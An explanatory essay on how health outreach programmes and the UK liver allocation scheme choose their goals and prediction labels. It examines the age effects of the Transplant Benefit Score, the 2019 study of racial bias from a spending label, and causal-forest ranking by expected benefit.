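The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who has enough of a drug to save either one person or five others should toss a coin, because each of the six has as much to lose as the others. An outreach programme could apply the same reasoning by drawing 1,000 of the 3,000 names at random. The draw would avert 40 admissions on average, 20 fewer than if every call went to group B. It would need no predictions, so gaps in group C's records couldn't lower anyone's chance of a call.

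A lottery seems right only when people have equal claims. It would give a comatose patient the same chance of a call as someone who started insulin yesterday. Health services therefore tend to aim for a narrower kind of equality. According to *An analysis of the UK national pancreas allocation scheme*, the British scheme follows a principle of equal access but gives patients points for factors such as tissue match. The Canadian liver forum wanted similar rates of death on the waiting list for every diagnosis. A scheme can make death rates more equal while making waiting times less equal, or the reverse.

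### Lower spending

Saving money is a legitimate goal when the budget is fixed, because an avoidable admission uses money that could have paid for someone else's care. Patients usually don't want to be in hospital, so preventing these admissions often helps them as well as saving money.

Saving money and improving health sometimes conflict. In 2001 the tobacco company Philip Morris apologised for a report it had commissioned on how much money the Czech government saved when smokers died early. Hardly anyone concluded that the government should encourage smoking. In outreach, aiming for savings works against people who have had too little care. Group C costs $4,000 a head partly because its illnesses have gone untreated. A successful phone call may raise that figure by sending someone to a specialist, and the call would then count as a failure if the programme were judged by spending.

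### When the contract sets the goal

Many programmes never debate any of this, because payment rules already determine which results earn money. Medicare pays private insurers more if they get at least four out of five stars in its quality ratings. Since 2004, family doctors in England have earned part of their income by meeting targets, such as keeping patients' blood pressure below a set level.

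Suppose a practice is paid for each patient who meets a systolic blood pressure target of 140, and it has time to call only one of two patients. Treatment would lower the first patient's pressure from 190 to 150 and the second's from 142 to 138. The first would probably gain far more protection from strokes, but only the second would earn the practice any money. Software that ranks patients by how likely they are to meet the target will put the second patient at the top, even if nobody at the practice believes that patient matters more.

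Other contracts pay out of the savings from avoided hospital care. Under the Medicare Shared Savings Program, groups of doctors and hospitals receive a share of the savings when their patients' care costs less than a benchmark. Care companies sign similar deals with insurers. Suppose the example programme hires a company and lets it keep half of what it saves. Suppose also that an admission costs $40,000 in group A, $12,000 in group B and $10,000 in group C.

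| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions averted by 1,000 calls | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Hospital spending averted | $800,000 | $720,000 | $400,000 |
| Company's half | $400,000 | $360,000 | $200,000 |

The company earns most by calling group A, where its calls avert the fewest admissions. With a flat fee of $10,000 for each averted admission, its income from the three groups would be $200,000, $600,000 and $400,000, so it would call group B. Paying for results gives a company a good reason to do the work well, but the price list also sets the goal, so a committee that has agreed on a goal should read the contract before it looks at the software.

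Tying payment to a measure can change how doctors treat patients. In the early 2000s, the US Medicare program began tracking how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving at the hospital, and hospitals had to report the figure to get their full annual payment increase. Pneumonia can take longer than four hours to confirm, so doctors had a reason to treat patients before they were sure of the diagnosis. *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar et al., 2007) compared patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in 2003 and 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, but the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. Medicare later extended the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

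### How the UK chose benefit for livers

The UK's liver transplant service did debate its goal. It has never had enough livers. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, counted 781 people on the liver transplant list in its report for the period to March 2025. Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need.

In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to find a better system for allocating donor livers. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), published by NHS Blood and Transplant, records that the group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. The British Liver Trust describes three goals that NHS Blood and Transplant considered. Need would put the sickest patients first. Utility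 would favour patients likely to live longest after the operation, which gets the most life out of each liver but leaves the sickest to die waiting. Benefit would favour patients who would gain the most extra life, which in practice means people who would die soon without a transplant and do well with one.

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain how the service compared need, utility and benefit as ways to allocate livers. Statisticians built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Using past patients whose data had not been used to build the models, they simulated who would have received each liver under each approach. Benefit did best when judged by deaths on the list and years of life, and the working group recommended it in November 2014.

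The group's instructions had already determined much of the goal. Deaths and years of life are both totals, so instructions to equalise waiting times could have led to a different system. The starting date for measuring survival also mattered. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that the UK judges a scheme by survival from the time patients join the list, rather than from the operation. If survival were measured from the operation, a service could improve its figures by turning away its sickest patients, because their deaths would not be counted.

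Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation tends to favour goals that are easy to calculate. Computers can easily add up years of life, but no committee wants to decide how many points to deduct from a patient who drank. They don't oppose maximising health gains, but they want a democratic process to choose that goal for better reasons than convenience. Most countries have not made this their goal, which *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* attributes partly to the difficulty of predicting how long someone will live after treatment.

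The new scheme began in March 2018. Its goal applies only to livers from donors who died of brain injury, who provide about half the supply. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to individual centres, most of which choose the patient in greatest need. Children and people with sudden liver failure have separate lists. A random draw sends one in ten of the livers that reach the main adult list to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who queue by waiting time. That proportion roughly matches their share of new patients.

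### What a five-year limit does to a young patient

When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable adult. It uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood tests, and six about the donor. The score is the number of days the patient can expect to live over the next five years with this liver, minus the number without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

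The words "over the next five years" turned out to matter a great deal. Take two invented patients whose futures are known exactly.

| | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 1 | 3 |
| Years left with a transplant | 12 | 35 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 11 | 32 |
| Gain counted over five years | 4 | 2 |
| Gain counted over ten years | 9 | 7 |

The younger patient would gain almost three times as much life from a transplant as the older patient but gets half the score. The calculation counts only the first five years after a transplant, and both patients would survive that long, so each is given five years. Their scores differ because the younger patient would live longer without a transplant, which lowers the score. Extending the limit to ten years would not change the order, and the younger patient would rank higher only if the limit were more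 than 14 years.

One reply is that giving this liver to the older patient could save both, because the younger patient has three years in which another may become available. This depends on the second liver arriving while the younger patient is still fit for surgery. In BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton says that younger patients deteriorate on the waiting list, which makes a successful transplant less likely.

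The developers chose five years because they had data readily available for that period and lacked longer follow-up. Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would undervalue younger patients. They also point out that the service chose benefit as its goal but, seemingly without intending to, ranked patients by something close to need. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected survival with a new liver is around four and a half years out of five. The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from that nearly constant number, so it effectively ranks patients by how soon they would die without one.

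Researchers in Edinburgh measured how the score differs by age. They took records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease, all with complete data and ill enough to qualify for the list, and added synthetic data to run the score's models. Patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, with a median of 56 in both groups on the UK's standard severity scale, but their median benefit score was 1,317, compared with 706 for the younger group. The models predicted similar survival after a transplant, 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Without a transplant, they predicted 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger, which accounts for almost all of the gap in scores. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before they were ill enough to join the list, while many younger ones had to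 become severely ill first.

Part of that gap may be real, since an older person with the same blood tests could well die sooner. The Edinburgh researchers could not say how much, because short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. They also modelled patients from a single unit, so their figures show whom the score favours but not how many younger people died because of it. Waiting times also suggest that the score favours older patients. According to BBC News, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than those over 60 before the scheme, and 156 days longer by 2023.

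### The case for the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant argues in its defence that fewer people die waiting. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became equal across ages. An older patient might call that the fairest result available, since a longer wait does less harm than a death. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any change to favour one group would disadvantage another.

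Later figures are less impressive. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% in the years after the change, compared with 10% to 11% before. One-year survival after transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, making the comparison harder. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the early improvement came from better predictions of who was about to die, or from sharing livers nationally, which the service began at the same time. If so, the UK could choose a different goal and still keep most of the gain.

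The organisation's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, defended the scheme to the BBC by saying that it must "transplant those who are most in need". That is a good argument for prioritising need, the goal the working group had passed over, and the score does behave as she described.

Monitoring did catch another fault. The models predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it, so people with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) shows that the monitoring committee had raised concerns about their offers by 2020. The score began using new estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

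### The review and what has come of it

The scheme's goal then came under formal review again. British Liver Trust invited patients and families to comment on the scheme's overall aims and on how well it worked. In April 2025 seven patient organisations sent a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked the service to have the calculation peer reviewed, explain it openly, count quality of life, and reconsider the weight given to age. They also wanted more discussion of how the other half of the livers are shared out, continued monitoring with patients involved, and publication of the consultation results.

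They argue for considering quality of life, which all three original goals leave out because they deal only with survival. One 46-year-old described an itch so constant that sleep and work were impossible. Another patient, who waited more than three years, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." A score based on QALYs would count these patients' relief as well as their extra years. The quality adjustment that disabled people have reason to fear would help people whose disability a transplant can cure.

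The committee's draft recommendations came out in September 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, summarised many of them in its reply, *NLOS*. The committee proposed a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to the usual measure of severity. It advised against using age as an unadjusted variable and recommended clearer objectives, a simpler design, an appeals process and a tool that lets people calculate their own scores. These proposals address the patient groups' concerns about age, openness and quality of life, though the committee accepted that there is not yet a well-tested way to measure quality of life in these patients. They would also move the UK back towards prioritising patients by need, defined more broadly than the risk of dying.

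The service has been slow to change the scheme before. According to the draft, changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. The NHS Blood and Transplant allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most adults by the Transplant Benefit Score. In November 2025 statisticians were working out what effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). A month later Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is a co-author of the Edinburgh study on age. For hearts, NHS Blood and Transplant announced in December 2026 that children would get higher priority from the following week, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after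 policy backlash* (2026) reported.

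## Choosing what the system predicts

The UK's liver service wanted to maximise extra years of life, and its statisticians could count those years because the service records when patients die. Outreach programmes often have a vaguer goal, such as helping the patients with the greatest health needs, which medical records don't measure directly.

Developers train the model to predict a label, which records one thing that happened to each patient in a given year. They give the model the labels for a past year, along with what the health service knew about each patient before that year began, such as age, diagnoses and medicines. The model adjusts its formula until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels, then applies the formula to today's patients. If the label is spending, the score is a forecast of spending, even if the product is marketed as predicting something else.

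Staff may not know what their software predicts. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical health system whose staff call their software a "risk engine" but can't say which risk it measures. Only the developer's promotional material reveals that the score predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year. The playbook calls what a system should predict its "ideal target" and what it does predict its "actual target".

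### The labels that stand in for need

| Label | What it misses | Whom it disfavours |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Illness that nobody has treated | People who struggle to get care |
| Avoidable spending, on emergency visits and hospital stays | Illness that has not yet reached a crisis | People who are getting worse slowly at home |
| Admissions | Illness that no hospital sees | People who avoid hospitals or can't easily reach one |
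| Number of active illnesses | How severe each illness is, and illnesses without a diagnosis | People with one severe illness, and people who rarely see a doctor |
| Death | Pain and disability | Younger people, and people whose illnesses disable but rarely kill |

Total spending is a popular prediction target partly because insurers already have that figure for every member, in the same unit. Avoidable spending is closer to what a nurse's call can change. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management works mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations, and that it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home.

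Hospital admissions measure the use of care, as spending does, though they seem more medical. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, examined four common models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days. They had concerns about the label in all four because hospital use depends on insurance, willingness to seek care and what local hospitals can offer. None of the studies testing these models compared their performance for Black and White patients.

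Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of a dangerous episode of heart failure next year. The first would go to hospital 90% of the time, and the second, who lives two hours from the hospital, would go 50% of the time, so their chances of admission are 36% and 20%. A perfectly accurate model of admissions will rank the first person well above the second, although they are equally ill.

Some labels are further still from health. A programme that phones new mothers with recorded advice, for example, may count how long they listen.

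Changing the label does not always change the list. In the example programme, group A comes first under both spending and admissions, and probably would under number of illnesses too. None of the five labels measures how much a call will help.

### The 2019 study of a spending label

Companies that sell risk scores usually keep the details secret, so outsiders can seldom check what effect a label has. Obermeyer and colleagues could check in their 2019 study because a large academic hospital gave them a commercial tool's scores, the data behind those scores, and the patients' later records. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

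The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's total medical spending, and its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their family doctor to consider enrolling them.

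At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Yet the tool predicted spending well for both groups, and an auditor who checked only the accuracy of its predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

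The two findings are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the gap. The researchers suggest it may come from difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors, but they could not say how much each contributed.

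To estimate how many people the label had kept out, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure overstates what a new label could achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict, which no programme can know about when it draws up its list.

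A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label, using two-thirds of the data, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3% and their share of the whole group's spending and illness.

| Label used in training | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
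|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total spending nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The patients selected by the two models accounted for similar shares of avoidable spending (18.7% and 18.2%), though those selected for illness accounted for less of total spending. An insurer might see that as a drawback, but an outreach programme can reduce only avoidable spending. An insurer interested only in savings would do better to use avoidable spending as the label, which also selects more Black patients than total spending does.

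### What the company and the regulators did next

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured people, and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to put better labels into a future version of the product. The 84% reduction comes from a test on stored data, and no published study appears to have measured how a revised product affected patients.

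The 2019 study didn't name the tool, but New York's regulators identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. In a letter dated October 25, 2019, the state's financial services and health departments told the company to show that the product was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but hospitals were using its predictions to decide who needed help.

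UnitedHealth's second defence, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, was that the score was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, similarly asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it.

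The 2019 data partly test this defence, because family doctors helped decide who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had ignored the doctors and chosen the same number of people at random from each level of the score, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the people with the most predicted illnesses at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors had extra information about their patients but undid little of the label's effect. Other hospitals may do better, but there is little evidence either way. *Challenges in predicting future high-cost patients for care management interventions* notes that US organisations choose patients through some mix of algorithms, past use of care and clinician referrals, and that few data show how well this works.

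The same team later worked with dozens of insurers, hospitals and public agencies. Obermeyer and colleagues write in their playbook that they replicated the result with other partners and found mismatched labels in other kinds of software. For example, clinics that predict missed appointments want to know who will choose not to come, but their records of missed appointments also include people who had no way to get there. The playbook describes poor labels as a more common source of bias than training data with too few people from a minority group.

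### Why extra predictors can make things worse

When a score performs poorly, developers often give the model more information. This generally helps if the label is right. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves that it can do harm when the label is wrong, because the extra information may improve the prediction of the label while moving the score further from what matters for the programme.

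Two hypothetical patients have the same recorded diagnoses, but one lives near a hospital and sees specialists often, while the other can rarely get an appointment. A model that uses only their diagnoses predicts that each will cost $10,000 next year. A model that also uses last year's spending correctly predicts $14,000 for the first patient and $6,000 for the second. However, the care they need would cost $8,000 for the first and $12,000 for the second, whose illnesses have gone untreated. Adding the spending data therefore makes the cost predictions accurate but increases their error as estimates of need from $2,000 to $6,000 per patient.

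The paper's general result can be written as V − 2C, the change in average squared error, measured against true need, when a predictor is added to the model. Among people who look alike on the other predictors, V is the variance that the added predictor gives the model's predictions, and C is the covariance between those predictions and true need. In the example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, V is 16 and C is −8, so the error rises by 32, from 4 to 36. If the label differed from true need only by random noise, C would equal V and the error would fall. If the predictor is unrelated to need, C is zero, so adding it raises the error whenever it changes any predictions.

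The researchers tested this on the data released with the 2019 study, which are synthetic to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict spending. The larger one had 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the smaller one had only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic illnesses the following year. The smaller model found more of these high-need patients whatever the size of the programme, and it also selected more Black patients.

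This qualifies the advice in Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook to focus on the label, on the grounds that a model with a biased label will be biased whatever its inputs. The smaller model was probably still biased, since it predicted spending, but leaving out 22 inputs reduced the bias. A hospital that can't persuade a supplier to change the label could at least ask it to remove past spending from the inputs. The hospital should test the change before relying on it, because C, unlike V, can't be calculated from ordinary records. Someone has to measure true need for at least a sample of patients, or assume how it relates to the predictor.

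### Comparing labels before training

The 2019 team found the effect of each label by building a full model for it. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, offer AEquity, a quicker check that needs only a small sample. It tests whether the people a label marks as high-risk are alike across groups.

AEquity uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses data and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers train it separately on high-risk Black patients and high-risk White patients, using increasingly large samples, and record how quickly its errors fall. They use the resulting curve to estimate how many patients the model needs to learn what each group looks like. They express the estimate as a power of two, so a difference of 1 means one group needs twice as many patients as the other. A large difference suggests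 that the label has put different kinds of people into the same category.

They tried this on 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, about 3% of the data available from the 2019 study. With total spending as the label, the two high-risk groups differed by 0.47, so one needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. Avoidable spending also produced a significant difference. With active chronic illnesses as the label, the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced significant differences, and the smallest was for chronic illnesses.

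The researchers also used a US national health survey to compare death within one year and death within five years as labels. The difference between Black and White people was 1.00 for the one-year label and 0.60 for the five-year label. A developer who has decided to predict death can therefore still reduce the difference between groups by changing the period.

AEquity reached the right answer on the 2019 data, but that answer was already known. It measures only whether groups resemble each other under a label. A label that omits pain for every group could pass, so AEquity can rule out a bad label but can't show that a label matches the goal. Users also have to choose in advance which groups to compare. Someone who compares only racial groups will not discover that a label disfavours people who live far from a hospital.

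### Choosing a label step by step

The first step is to write down the goal and the decision the score will inform. "Find high-risk patients" is too vague to rule out any label. A more specific goal, such as "Call the 1,000 people whose chronic illnesses are most likely to get worse this year", makes total spending a weaker choice of label, because spending includes planned surgery and childbirth.

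The next step is to list candidate labels, which should start from the goal and only then turn to the records. Obermeyer and colleagues describe how their playbook team did this for an emergency department that sorted patients partly by how many resources they were likely to use. Doctors and experienced nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss. Data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes that the hospital recorded. By this measure, the existing rule caught critical conditions more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

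The team should then train a model on each candidate and compare the lists of patients the models select. Measures of accuracy are a poor guide to how much these lists differ. In the 2019 experiment, all three models predicted one another's labels reasonably well but selected very different people. For each list, the team can calculate the share of patients from each group, their average age and how ill they turned out to be. A hospital that has bought a finished score can make a similar check by plotting the average number of illnesses at each score level, with a separate line for each group of patients. If the score measures need, the lines should lie on top of each other. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), a model can pass the usual fairness checks and still predict the wrong quantity. The paper adds a statistical test of whether a finished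 model predicts its target better than it predicts something it shouldn't be tracking, such as a patient's race.

Before settling on a label, the team should ask clinicians to review the records of patients who would lose their place. Suppose a programme that can call 1,000 patients is considering predicting active illnesses instead of spending. Both models select the same 700 patients, and each selects 300 others. Clinicians read 50 records from each group of 300 without knowing which model selected them. They say they would want to call 20 of the 50 patients from the spending group and 35 of the 50 from the illness group. This suggests that the new label would lose about 120 worthwhile calls and gain about 210. If most of the 20 patients whom the new label would miss have a single severe illness, such as advanced kidney disease, the team could make severe illnesses count for more.

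The programme should choose the records at random rather than let the reviewers choose them. When clinicians in a Medicare primary care programme could adjust risk scores by hand, they were slightly less likely to review the scores of their Black patients. When they did review a score, they were more likely to raise it for a Black patient than for a White patient with the same starting score. Reviewers will also struggle with people whose records are nearly empty, so it may be worth phoning a few of those people.

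### If every label is biased

Choosing a label carefully is worthwhile even though any label comes from a health system that treats people unequally. Obermeyer and colleagues concede much of this problem in the playbook. Counts of illness also favour people with good access to care, because a patient has to see a doctor before anyone can diagnose a chronic illness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) accepts that developers often have to use a stand-in and recommends sensitivity analysis, which means working out how wrong the stand-in would have to be to change the conclusion.

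In the 2019 figures, Black patients at the automatic cut-off had 4.8 recorded illnesses on average, and White patients had 3.8. For the two groups to be equally ill, doctors would have had to miss about a fifth of the White patients' illnesses and none of the Black patients'. Since Black patients had more trouble getting care, doctors probably missed a larger share of their illnesses, so the true gap was probably larger than the recorded one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats a result that holds under different plausible assumptions of this kind as evidence that the evaluation is valid.

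Using several measures also helps if they have different faults. In the 2019 study, Black patients had more diagnoses, higher blood pressure and higher average blood sugar than White patients with the same score. A laboratory measures blood sugar the same way for everyone who has the test. Deciding how many mild illnesses should count as much as one severe illness still requires a value judgement.

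The objection is strongest when the label is missing for the people who matter most. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the data include it and 0 otherwise. Anyone who overlooks Z will read each missing result as a zero. In a programme for people with diabetes, that would mean treating everyone without a blood sugar test as healthy.

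One organisation in the playbook avoided this mistake by training its model only on patients who had taken the test, then applying it to those who hadn't. This assumes that untested people resemble tested people with similar records, which may be false. The organisation therefore planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted blood sugar. In early results, the model disproportionately picked out patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

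## Ranking by risk or by expected benefit

Even a model trained on a well-chosen label predicts only what will happen to a patient, not whether a nurse's call would change it. Ranking patients by how much a call would help can produce a very different list from ranking them by risk.

In the example programme, a risk score puts all of group A first, although a call is expected to reduce the risk of admission by only 2 percentage points there, compared with 6 in group B. Preventing one admission takes 50 calls in group A but only about 17 in group B.

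Expected benefit equals a patient's risk multiplied by the share of that risk that the help removes. A call removes one-twentieth of group A's 40% risk, or 2 points, and two-fifths of group B's 15% risk, or 6 points. If it removed 15% of group A's risk, both groups would gain 6 points. Ranking by risk is therefore a sensible shortcut when help removes roughly the same share of everyone's risk. Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, observe that many programmes assume the riskiest patients will benefit most. According to *Preventing hospital readmissions importance of impactibility* (2018), it isn't clear whether such programmes work better for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones.

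### Estimating what a call changes

A programme can check a risk score at the end of the year by seeing which patients went into hospital, but it can't check a benefit score that way. Each patient either got a call or didn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Comparing patients before and after they join a programme doesn't solve this. Programmes tend to enrol people when they are doing badly, and many then improve without extra help. The Camden Coalition, a care organisation in New Jersey, enrolled people while they were in hospital. Their chance of being admitted was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell about as much among similar patients who weren't in the programme.

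The estimate has to come from comparing similar people who did and didn't get the help. Suppose the records contain 200 people who have just started insulin. Nurses called 100 of them, of whom 9 went into hospital, compared with 15 of the other 100. The estimated benefit is 6 percentage points. In symbols, the expected benefit for people with recorded characteristics x is

b(x) = E[Y₀ − Y₁ | X = x]

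where Y₀ is 1 if a person would go into hospital without a call and 0 if not, Y₁ is the same with a call, and E is the average over everyone with those characteristics.

The hard part is deciding which characteristics make two patients similar, since a medical record can hold thousands. A causal forest is a machine learning method that searches for the characteristics that change how much people benefit. It works roughly like this:

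1. Take past records of patients with and without the help, draw a random sample and split it in half.
2. In the first half, try dividing the patients by one characteristic after another, such as being over 65 or taking more than eight medicines. Keep the division that makes the estimated benefit differ most between the two sides. A risk model would instead keep the division that best separates people who went into hospital from people who didn't.
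3. Divide each side again in the same way, but stop while every group still contains people with and without the help. The result is called a tree.
4. Sort the second half of the sample into these groups and measure the benefit in each. These patients played no part in choosing the groups, so a chance pattern in the first half is less likely to distort the estimate.
5. Grow thousands of trees from new random samples. A new patient's expected benefit combines the estimates from the groups that the patient falls into.

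*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) gives a made-up example of a tree in which a treatment prevents harm in women over 65 but causes harm in men with systolic blood pressure below 140.

For the method to work, every group must include both patients who got a call and patients who didn't. If nurses have never called patients like those in group C, the forest has to extrapolate the effect of a call from patients who differ from them. The method also assumes that no factor missing from the records affects both who gets a call and who goes into hospital.

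Suppose that nurses' calls have no effect on hospital admissions in a group of 1,000 people. Half have stable housing and a 10% chance of admission, while the other half have recently lost their homes and have a 30% chance. The records don't mention housing. Nurses reach 400 of the people with stable housing and 100 of those who lost their homes. Of the 500 people they reach, 70 (14%) are admitted, compared with 130 (26%) of the 500 they don't reach. The forest would estimate that the calls reduce admissions by 12 percentage points, even though their true effect is zero.

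Choosing at random whom to call removes this problem, because housing then has no systematic effect on who gets a call. A programme that can't call everyone could assign some of its calls by lot and learn from the results.

### The Washington State study

Sheth and colleagues (2026) compared the two rankings in a working programme, studying 9,266 people on Medicaid at clinics linked to Providence, a health system in Washington State. The company Waymark supplied the care teams. From May to August 2024, every clinic ranked patients by their risk of an acute visit, meaning an emergency department visit or a hospital admission, and the teams concentrated on the 30% at highest risk. In September, one set of clinics began re-ranking this 30% by expected benefit, estimated with a causal forest. The other clinics kept the risk ranking.

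The two methods ranked very different patients highest. Only 20.4% of patients overlapped between the top third by risk and the top third by benefit. If that is the share of one list that also appeared on the other, it is below the 33% expected by chance from two unrelated rankings, so the benefit score tended to favour lower-risk people within the group. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that benefit ranking favoured patients with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses and more practical problems, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for a medicine. Risk ranking favoured people with several long-term illnesses and many past hospital visits.

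From September to December, patients at the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected (a member-month is one person enrolled for one month). Re-ordering the list therefore appears to have cut acute visits by about half. The researchers compared the change over time at the clinics that switched with the change at those that didn't, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups.

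This effect is remarkably large, given that patients at both sets of clinics could receive the same help, and it is hard to reconcile with the study's other main result. Care teams completed at least one contact with 2,845 people, or 31% of the total, and among those patients benefit ranking was associated with 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months. If the ranking made no difference to anyone else, the reduction across all patients should be 31% of 208.4, or about 64. The reported reduction is 28 larger. To account for the difference, patients without a completed contact would need to have had about 41 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months, more than a third below their expected rate.

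Sheth and colleagues say the overall effect is large because everyone in the comparison was at high risk. High risk could make both figures large, but it doesn't explain why the overall effect is bigger than the contacted patients could produce.

Chance might explain the discrepancy. The 95% confidence interval for contacted patients is 133 to 284 fewer visits, which implies 41 to 87 fewer across all patients and overlaps with the reported interval of 72 to 113. Voicemails and texts may also have helped people who never completed a contact, though teams at the other clinics left messages too. The figure for contacted patients is also uncertain because the ranking influences whom the teams contact, so the groups being compared may differ.

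The clinics that switched may also have been improving for other reasons. Providence and Waymark didn't choose them at random, but partly for their readiness and partly because they had enough past outreach data. The researchers found no significant difference between the two sets of clinics among lower-risk patients, who weren't eligible for outreach. That is evidence against a general improvement, but a clinic could get better at looking after its most frequent visitors without affecting lower-risk patients much. The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the result away if it was associated with both the choice of clinic and the number of visits by a ratio of 1.5. They consider that a demanding condition, but clinics can easily differ by that much. Before matching, for example, 18.5% of patients at the clinics that switched were Black, compared with 8.9% at the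 others.

The paper's figures for the months before the switch are also hard to reconcile. The text gives about 188 acute visits per 1,000 member-months, but a table of patient characteristics gives about 0.09 visits per person. The table's figure works out to about 90 visits per 1,000 member-months if it covers one month, and less than 25 if it covers all four months.

Four of the five authors work for Waymark and hold stock options in it. The company is paid from the savings when acute visits fall, and the authors disclose that it may profit from the algorithm. They have published the code, so others can inspect the method, but the patient data aren't public. The study is good evidence that the two rankings select different people. Its estimate of how many visits the switch prevented should be tested in an independent randomised trial before anyone relies on it.

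### How other programmes compare

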